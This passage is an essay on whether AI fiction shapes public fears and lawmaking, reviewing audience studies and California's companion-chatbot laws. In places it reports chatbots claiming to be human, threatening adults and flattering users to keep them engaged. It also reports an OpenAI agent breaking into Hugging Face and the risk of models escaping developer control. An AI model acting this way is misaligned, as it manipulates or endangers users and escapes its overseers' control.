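The experiments have limits as a test of distraction. The immediate harms that most worried people were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, not emotional dependence or a talking toy. Rating scales also let people report worry about every harm, whereas a parent with five minutes to speak at a school meeting has to choose one. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but based their test of distraction on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result does not show what happens to research funding and regulators' attention.

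### Does it matter how people describe the machine?

In June 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues reported on people who had read longer texts, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* In their "Doomsday" condition, 97 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles about its catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

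The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if opinions had changed with how likely the same data would be if opinions hadn't. The evidence favoured a change in opinions about AI's effect on society by about 147,000 to 1, and about safety testing by 37 to 1. It was inconclusive on fear of losing control to AI, the main theme of rogue-AI plots. On whether AI will replace human workers, it favoured no change by 7 to 1.

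The 37-to-1 result on safety testing is less secure than it looks. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of the reading. They asked the same question about AI's effect on society both times, but they compared the 97 readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of people who had read something else.

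In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles described the systems in human terms, such as by referring to how models "think", and the others described the same systems without those terms. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions.

Stories about AI nearly always give the machine a mind. If a few human-like verbs were enough to frighten people, most of these stories would presumably frighten them. Judging by the Doomsday condition, what a text reports about AI may matter more than its vocabulary. But a film gives its machine a face, a voice and a motive, so it makes AI seem much more human than these articles did.

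Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues tested fiction. Their participants read news and warnings about real technology, which they could take as true. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian narratives, though not about AI. The narratives made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but there was no sign that they reduced trust in politics. Fiction can therefore shift opinions, but it is hard to predict which ones.

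### What does a whole film do?

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested a complete film about household AI. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, in which a robot cares for an old burglar, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about journalists and the inventor of a time machine. They then asked how clear an idea the students had of what a robot carer does, how well such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one for themselves or a relative.

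Participants who had watched *Robot & Frank* felt they had a clearer idea of robot carers, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large about two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. The estimated difference in willingness was 0.16 points, and with so few participants the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

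Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film had an indirect effect. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that robot carers fitted the student's principles, and each extra point of agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect on willingness of 0.30 points.

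However, only the choice of film was random, so the links between clarity, principles and willingness are correlations. A student who already liked robots might well give high scores on all three. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of robot carers puts some people off, which could cancel out the gain.

The experiment supports the claim that a story can make a household technology easier to picture, but it gives weaker support to the claim that stories help people grasp harms. The students reported how clear their own ideas were, and nobody checked whether those ideas were accurate. The robot in the film is also a pleasant companion, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a dangerous machine might have had a more negative effect.

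*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, describes a later experiment in which 128 engineering students answered questions after watching films and reading an article about people and robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But the published results don't show what the students thought beforehand, so the films may not have changed anyone's mind.

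### Are science fiction fans more afraid of AI?

A single film may be too little to change anyone's fears. According to cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres. If years of science fiction teach viewers that thinking machines are dangerous, people who watch a lot of it should be more afraid of AI than others.

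The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked for a link between science fiction and attitudes to autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Writing for the politics site Good Authority, they describe surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Half the sample first said which science fiction films and series they had seen, then answered questions about the weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order.

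Neither the phrase nor the reminder of science fiction changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. The reminder strengthened this opposition only among the most devoted fans. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

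When Young and Carpenter let people explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a campaign against autonomous weapons didn't depend on whether its name included "killer robots". She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

Surveys about AI in general have produced conflicting results. Pintér reports that Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 Americans in 2015 and found that those who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of robots and AI. The link remained after they accounted for differences such as age.

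For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They found no overall link between how much science fiction people watched and their support for AI at the start, and viewing didn't predict how that support changed. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, heavy viewers were no more likely than others to describe a danger. More people named Alexa (45) than *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet (35).

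Watching science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for those who rarely watched it. Among regular viewers, predicted support was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that cheerful news makes menacing films look exaggerated, and that menacing scenes make better conversation. Together, these combinations explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later support.

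Frequent viewers may even be more enthusiastic about technology that films portray as frightening. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, they were more likely to support developing ways to upload human minds to computers, a process that goes horribly wrong in several episodes of *Black Mirror*.

These surveys can't establish how science fiction affects people, because people choose what to watch. Someone who loves gadgets may watch more science fiction and also welcome new inventions, while someone who already fears machines may enjoy films that confirm the fear. Either tendency could link viewing to attitudes even if no film changed anyone's opinion. Interviewing the same people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, helps show which came first, the viewing or the attitude, but viewers may still differ in ways the survey didn't measure. Most of these surveys also counted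 watching *Star Trek* the same as watching *The Terminator*.

James Bingaman, one of Brewer's colleagues, had earlier led an experiment that avoids some of these problems. It paired texts about AI with pictures of friendly helper robots or villains such as Skynet and Ultron, the robot in an *Avengers* film. Support for AI was lowest when a villain appeared beside a text about AI's dangers, and highest when a helper appeared beside a text about its benefits. Film images may therefore strengthen the message of the text beside them. But the experiment measured support for AI in general, so it can't show whether a villain's picture makes anyone less concerned about present harms.

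### How do people use films to talk about AI?

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 non-STEM university students in Budapest. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

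The students found it easy to imagine bad futures, and about a third used film titles as shorthand for them. Asked to describe a bad future, one answered "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Only eight thought it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. Some students knew the films' ideas without having watched them. One hadn't seen *Terminator* but still felt its influence, and another knew about machine takeovers from friends and internet jokes.

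Students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, but most gave few details and stayed close to the present. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and argue that people who can't picture a good future will find it harder to work towards one. *Her* was one of the few films that students mentioned as a positive example.

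Most of the students thought that science fiction exaggerates real problems, though six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. One said that the films have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". The students generally placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. British focus groups on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology had used science fiction similarly. According to Pintér, Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger found in 2008 that people often mentioned films jokingly or critically, to illustrate a point rather than to prove it.

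Several students said that dystopias raise important questions about control, dependence and autonomy, however unlikely the plots, which supports the claim that stories help people discuss AI. But Vicsek and Pinter warn that people can take a real concern less seriously when it resembles a film. A student in 2021 described films in which people become emotionally attached to a machine, then said she couldn't imagine this happening to her. A later trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a month of friendly conversation with an AI is enough to make some people sad when a chat ends.

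Scientists who blame public worries on films can avoid discussing whether the worries are reasonable. Kitzinger calls this the "sci-fi alibi", according to Pintér. If a parent who objects to a talking toy mentions *M3GAN*, the objection could be dismissed this way even if it is about where the recordings go.

Vicsek and Pinter think the interviews also lend some support to the distraction claim, since students talked at length about distant uprisings and less about problems such as biased algorithms. But the interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, so the students had little reason to bring up present harms. The sample was also small, young and from one city.

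### What changed once people had used AI?

Many students in the earlier interviews had used only simple assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI, so films were often their main source of ideas. Students in the later group had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney and drew on that experience, talking more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. They were also less sure that machines can't be creative, and some worried that AI was already taking over artists' work.

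Some students who had used AI thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films' old plots more plausible, while others thought it exposed the exaggeration. The earlier and later interviews were with different people, and AI had been in the news constantly in between, so using the products may not explain the change. But in a 2013 study that Pintér summarises, people who met a real robot also adjusted their earlier hopes and fears.

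Students in both groups grew up with *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. The later group still seems to have turned its attention to present harms fairly readily once the technology was part of their own lives, which suggests that such stories don't stop people from noticing those harms.

Real cases may also move the public more than predictions of catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people involved, while those about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. They also report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press began to cover suicides that families linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that this coverage prompted searches, but other news could have contributed.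 The work comes from organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and none of the messages was fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but fear that Hollywood spectacle makes the danger look like something for superheroes to deal with. If so, the films could mainly make people take the danger of a takeover less seriously, rather than distract them from everyday harms.

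### Which claim does the evidence favour?

The evidence modestly favours the claim that stories help people think about AI over the claim that they distract from its present harms. The margin is not larger because the strongest evidence against distraction comes from headlines that people read once. Years of films could still have an effect that a single session can't detect.

Showing that people use a story is also easier than showing that it leads them to the right problem. In an American survey that Pintér describes, people rated *Black Mirror* the most realistic of the works about AI they considered. The series is much closer to household products than *Terminator* is, but the survey didn't test whether the show's viewers were better at spotting a harmful product.

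Of the experiments described here, only the one with *Robot & Frank* used a story about household AI, and it measured willingness to use a robot, not concern about harm. None tested whether watching *M3GAN* changes what people would check before buying an AI toy, or whether watching *Her* affects whether they can tell when a chatbot is flattering them. Pintér's review also found few experiments on science fiction and attitudes to AI, and a lack of long-term studies of its effects.

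## Do these stories steer lawmakers?

Stories about AI often appear in political speeches and occasionally help get a subject discussed, but they have had little visible influence on the rules for companion chatbots. California's 2025 law, one of the first, was mainly a response to a boy's death, which his mother described to legislators.

### Three things a story can do

Fiction most often appears in lawmaking as a rhetorical flourish. Martone wrote in *Written Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone* (2025), submitted for a US Senate hearing, that chatbots "are no longer science fiction". A speaker at an earlier hearing, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, called the prospect of human-level AI "very far from science fiction". California's Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) that companion chatbots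 had gone "from science fiction to ubiquity", and used the same words nine months later in *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). Journalists also use fiction this way, as in Route Fifty's *‘More research needed’ on regulating human and AI relationships* (2025), which opens with *Her*. In the US Senate and California examples, "science fiction" just means something that isn't real, and the proposals would be the same without the phrase.

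A story can also put a subject on the agenda. At Camp David in 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. That October, Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. But the White House had announced on 21 July, nine days after the film opened, that it was preparing an order, so the film is very unlikely to have prompted it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

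There is better evidence that the film *WarGames* influenced policy. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan saw it in June 1983 and asked his top general whether someone could break into military computers. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The screenwriters had consulted an expert who had warned about such break-ins for years, so the film brought an existing concern to someone with the power to act on it. In the film, a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, but the directive dealt with the more ordinary problem of intruders.

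The best evidence that a story can shape the text of a rule is the European Parliament's resolution on robotics of February 2017, which passed by 396 votes to 123. Its opening references to Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and the robots of the Czech playwright Karel Čapek are decorative, but a later passage treats Asimov's laws as principles for the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can turn the laws into computer code. The resolution also suggested considering giving the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they cause.

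More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, blaming the idea partly on "a robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction". But the idea may not have come from fiction, since companies are already legal persons. The resolution was only a request to the European Commission, which never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have no legal personality. The resolution also contained a less famous warning, which has held up better, that children, elderly people and people with disabilities could become emotionally attached to robots.

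### Does California's SB 243 answer cases or plots?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records final votes of 59–1 in the Assembly and 33–3 in the Senate. The table compares the main provisions of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with the cases and research that supporters cited, and with the nearest plot in fiction.

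| Provision | Case or evidence | Nearest plot |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could take it for a human | A Belgian man reportedly came to believe his chatbot was a real person | Machines that pass for people, as in *Blade Runner* |
| A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line | Megan Garcia's testimony that her son's chatbot never referred him to one | None among the well-known stories |
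| A reminder every three hours for users known to be minors to take a break | Her son's prolonged use, and research linking heavy use to loneliness | "The Veldt" |
| Limits on sexual material for known minors | Garcia's allegation that chatbots groomed her son | Hardly told |
| A warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Garcia's testimony that app stores listed the app as safe from age 12 | None |
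| Annual reports on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | A lack of public figures | None |

The law also lets people who suffer an injury because of a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death, supported the bill at two hearings. In July 2025 she told an Assembly committee that the chatbot had offered her son no help when he confided in it and had never said "I am not human, I'm an AI" (CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). These two complaints closely match the first two provisions in the table. Her July testimony can't have suggested those provisions, because they were already in the March version of the bill. But her lawsuit was already public, and the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, named her son's death among his reasons for the bill.

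Several members told her that her testimony had affected them, and two asked to become co-authors. A third, Diane Dixon, changed her vote from no to yes before the hearing ended, though she didn't explain why.

When Padilla told the committee that "we've seen this movie before", he meant the history of alcohol, tobacco and social media, whose makers had also resisted regulation. The background analysis for the same hearing, *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, goes back to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. The most prominent story in it is *Game of Thrones*, because a Character.AI chatbot that talked to Garcia's son was named after one of its characters.

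The requirement that chatbots disclose they are artificial is the one most plausibly traced to fiction. In 2017, the law professor Tim Wu proposed a "Blade Runner" law against programs that pose as human, and the next year California passed a narrower law covering bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote. Wu took the name from the film, but he was trying to address fake accounts on social media. For SB 243, the committee cited a WIRED test in which a customer service bot readily agreed to hide that it was AI.

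The notice is also the provision with the weakest evidence. Research quoted in a later committee analysis suggests that people often know a companion chatbot isn't a person and still find the relationship meaningful. SB 243 would barely affect the plot of *Her*, the film it most resembles. Theodore knows what Samantha is from the moment he installs her, so a notice wouldn't have told him anything. He is also an adult, so he wouldn't get the reminders to take a break, and the law doesn't cover what happens when a companion disappears.

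Lawmakers can read too much into research as well as fiction. Padilla told the committee that evidence showed companion chatbots don't cure loneliness and are "a dangerous catalyst" for people already struggling. He cited the trial by OpenAI and MIT, but it couldn't show that heavy use had caused anyone's loneliness.

### What changed before SB 243 passed?

The July version of the bill went further than the final law. It would have made companies prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing. The committee's example was an unprompted message saying "I miss you". Companies would also have had to pay for independent audits, report how often their chatbots brought up suicide, and tell every user at the start of each conversation that the chatbot wasn't human.

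None of this survived. The California Legislature's analysis of the September version, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), shows that the notice was by then required only where a reasonable person would be misled. Fiction can't explain these cuts. Technology companies' trade groups had objected that the audits and notices were costly and unnecessary. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the bill too imprecise to satisfy the First Amendment. Padilla said he was trying to word it very narrowly for that reason, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns*.

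The longest argument was about which chatbots to cover. TechNet, a trade group, wanted to leave out general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini because their makers hadn't built them for companionship. Chris Ward, a member of the Assembly committee, answered that a product should be judged by what it does, whatever its makers call it. On 27 August, the day after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, Padilla argued in a letter to his colleagues that their son's case made it necessary to keep general-purpose chatbots in the bill (California State Senate, 2025).

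The law covers any AI that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it exempts bots used only for work such as customer service or research. The assistant in *Her* would be covered, but Padilla cited a lawsuit as evidence, and the committee cited a newspaper profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

SB 243 exempts smart speakers unless they sustain a relationship with the user or are likely to stir the user's emotions. The law would therefore cover a speaker that behaved like PAT in *Smart House*, but not one that only sets timers. M3GAN would probably have to suggest a break to Cady every three hours, but the law doesn't address the killings in the film.

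One provision of SB 243 doesn't fully cover the case behind it. Garcia alleges months of sexual conversation in text, but the provision restricts sexually explicit visual material and chatbots directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so a sexual role play in words could fall outside it. Padilla's follow-up bill, SB 300, would remove the word "visual" and require companies to prevent such material rather than take reasonable measures against it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 300 cites Reuters' report on Meta's internal chatbot rules. As of July 2026, the bill had passed one Assembly committee and gone to another, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

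### The stricter law of 2026

Newsom signed SB 1119, a much longer law about children and companion chatbots, on 10 September 2026 (CBS News, *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids*, 2026). Legislators named it after Adam Raine, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to have safety plans and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

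In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. He said it might amount to a total ban. Early in 2026, the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbot safety. Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and the two dropped the measure. The new law, SB 1119, included parts of that measure, and OpenAI supported it.

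*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood on 25 June. By default, the bill would limit a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and the chatbot would keep no memory of a conversation after 48 hours. Only a parent could change these settings. It would also bar chatbots from claiming to be conscious or human, asking for gifts, showing advertisements during a chat or discouraging a child from taking breaks. Companies would face annual audits and penalties of up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation.

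The rule against claiming to be conscious had a more immediate source than *Her*, though it sounds like a response to the film. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about reports from parents. Some parents said chatbots talking to children had claimed to be real people and to feel abandoned. Others said chatbots had threatened to use weapons against adults who tried to separate them from a child. The complaints were unverified and the threats were only verbal, but they are the closest parallel to *M3GAN* in the committee's analysis.

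SB 1119 also covers sycophancy, which hardly any stories besides "Liar!" are about. The June version barred "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defined sycophancy as validating what a user wants, with the main purpose or effect of keeping them engaged. Sycophancy was excessive if it was likely to undermine the user's ability to make their own decisions. The committee took the test for "excessive" from California's privacy law, which uses similar words for manipulative website designs. Herbie, the robot in Asimov's "Liar!", might not break the rule, because he doesn't care whether people keep talking.

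Supporters of the bill pointed to AI companies' plans to use private conversations for advertising, so lawmakers need not have taken the idea of restricting it from fiction. The restriction looks more like a response to the plot of "Common People" than the bill's other provisions do, because the committee's list of cases includes no child harmed by an advertisement in a chat, but lawmakers can act before a harm occurs.

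*Her* appears once in the analysis, because OpenAI's Sam Altman had compared ChatGPT to the AI in the film. The committee's staff used his comparison to argue that general-purpose chatbots can be companions too, which gave the film a small part in the case for regulating ChatGPT. Frankenstein appears in a quotation from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that restricting the monster's speech probably wouldn't violate Dr Frankenstein's rights. The example helps explain why a company might have no free-speech claim over what its chatbot writes, but the legal argument works without it.

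### Other regulators

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's. It also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular notices that the companion isn't human. According to the California committee, by July 2026 New York had passed a stricter bill, S 9051, which built on the one Newsom had vetoed. Two groups asked Padilla to copy parts of it, and the committee suggested doing so to make the prohibition on simulated affection or friendship with children clearer.

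In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they build, test, make money from and safeguard their chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The companies included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI. The Commission can demand this information without accusing a company of breaking the law. The inquiry itself places no new duties on chatbot makers, and such studies can take years. One on social media companies began in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024.

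The Commission has used a film to explain the risk, though. In May 2023, one of its lawyers, Michael Atleson, began a blog post with *Ex Machina*, in which a robot with its own aims manipulates a man into freeing it. Atleson called the plot pure speculation, then warned companies against using chatbots to steer people into harmful purchases and other bad decisions.

### What does the timing suggest?

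Newsom signed SB 243 almost twelve years after *Her* opened in December 2013, but less than twelve months after Garcia filed her lawsuit. The first widely reported death came before the lawsuit. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper described the suicide of a man who had talked with a chatbot about climate change for weeks. His widow believed the chatbot had encouraged him.

This order of events suggests that the deaths prompted the laws, but other facts could also help explain it. A law on companion chatbots would have had very little to regulate in 2013, and ChatGPT's rapid growth after 2022 gave lawmakers a reason to act even without the lawsuits. The text and the testimony are better evidence because they show which cases legislators cited for which duties. They can't show whether legislators also had in mind something they didn't mention, such as *Her*, which some of them have surely seen.

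Regulators sometimes act on problems less serious than a death. In February 2023, a month before the Belgian report, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and the lack of any real age check. It fined the company €5 million in 2025. Press reports and tests of the app had prompted the order, so a documented problem came first here too.

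### Does fiction lead to excessive rules?

According to a law article published at Santa Clara University, these stories do steer lawmakers. The best example is the 2017 European resolution, which proposed an elaborate legal status, "electronic persons", for a kind of robot that didn't exist. But critics stopped the proposal from becoming law, partly by pointing out how much it owed to fiction.

Businesses have called California's chatbot rules excessive, but their objections concern audits, vague definitions and time limits, none of which came from a story about AI. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that nobody could apply a term like "sycophantic" consistently, and that severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" is hard to define when children differ so much. TechNet objected that the time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.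 Some of these objections are reasonable.

Worried parents and a few terrible cases can also produce an overly broad law without any influence from fiction. On the day he signed SB 1119, Newsom approved a law that bars under-16s from social media with "addictive" features such as endless scrolling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had called the social media bill "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed", and had criticised SB 243 in similar terms.

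### Do rogue-AI stories draw regulators away from present harms?

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) that writers make machines human-like or autonomous for drama. She says that taking this literally distracts from what governments and companies already do with AI, such as scoring people, nudging their behaviour, discriminating against them and watching them. She doesn't want writers to stop, since she thinks their robots work well as metaphors for human problems.

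The companion chatbot laws don't support her claim. They deal with suicide, sexual content, manipulation and children's data, and none mentions a machine seizing power. But this is fairly weak evidence against it, because a law about companion chatbots will naturally address the harms of companion chatbots. If stories do distract lawmakers, the effect would show up in laws that never passed because legislators were busy with something else.

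On 29 September 2025, two weeks before he signed SB 243, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model escaping its developer's control, as in rogue-AI fiction. The same legislature passed both laws within days of each other, so concern about the distant danger didn't prevent action on the present one. This is only one state and one session, and lawmakers had reasons other than films to worry about control, including researchers' warnings. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes loss of control look less distant.

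Laws based on real cases can also miss present harms. A grieving parent with a lawsuit and a chat log makes a powerful witness, but an adult who has slowly lost touch with friends is unlikely to testify. California requires break reminders only for minors, although the Belgian man was in his thirties and many of the people in the lawsuits against OpenAI were adults. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, asked legislators to extend SB 1119 to users of all ages, but the June version still limited most protections to children.
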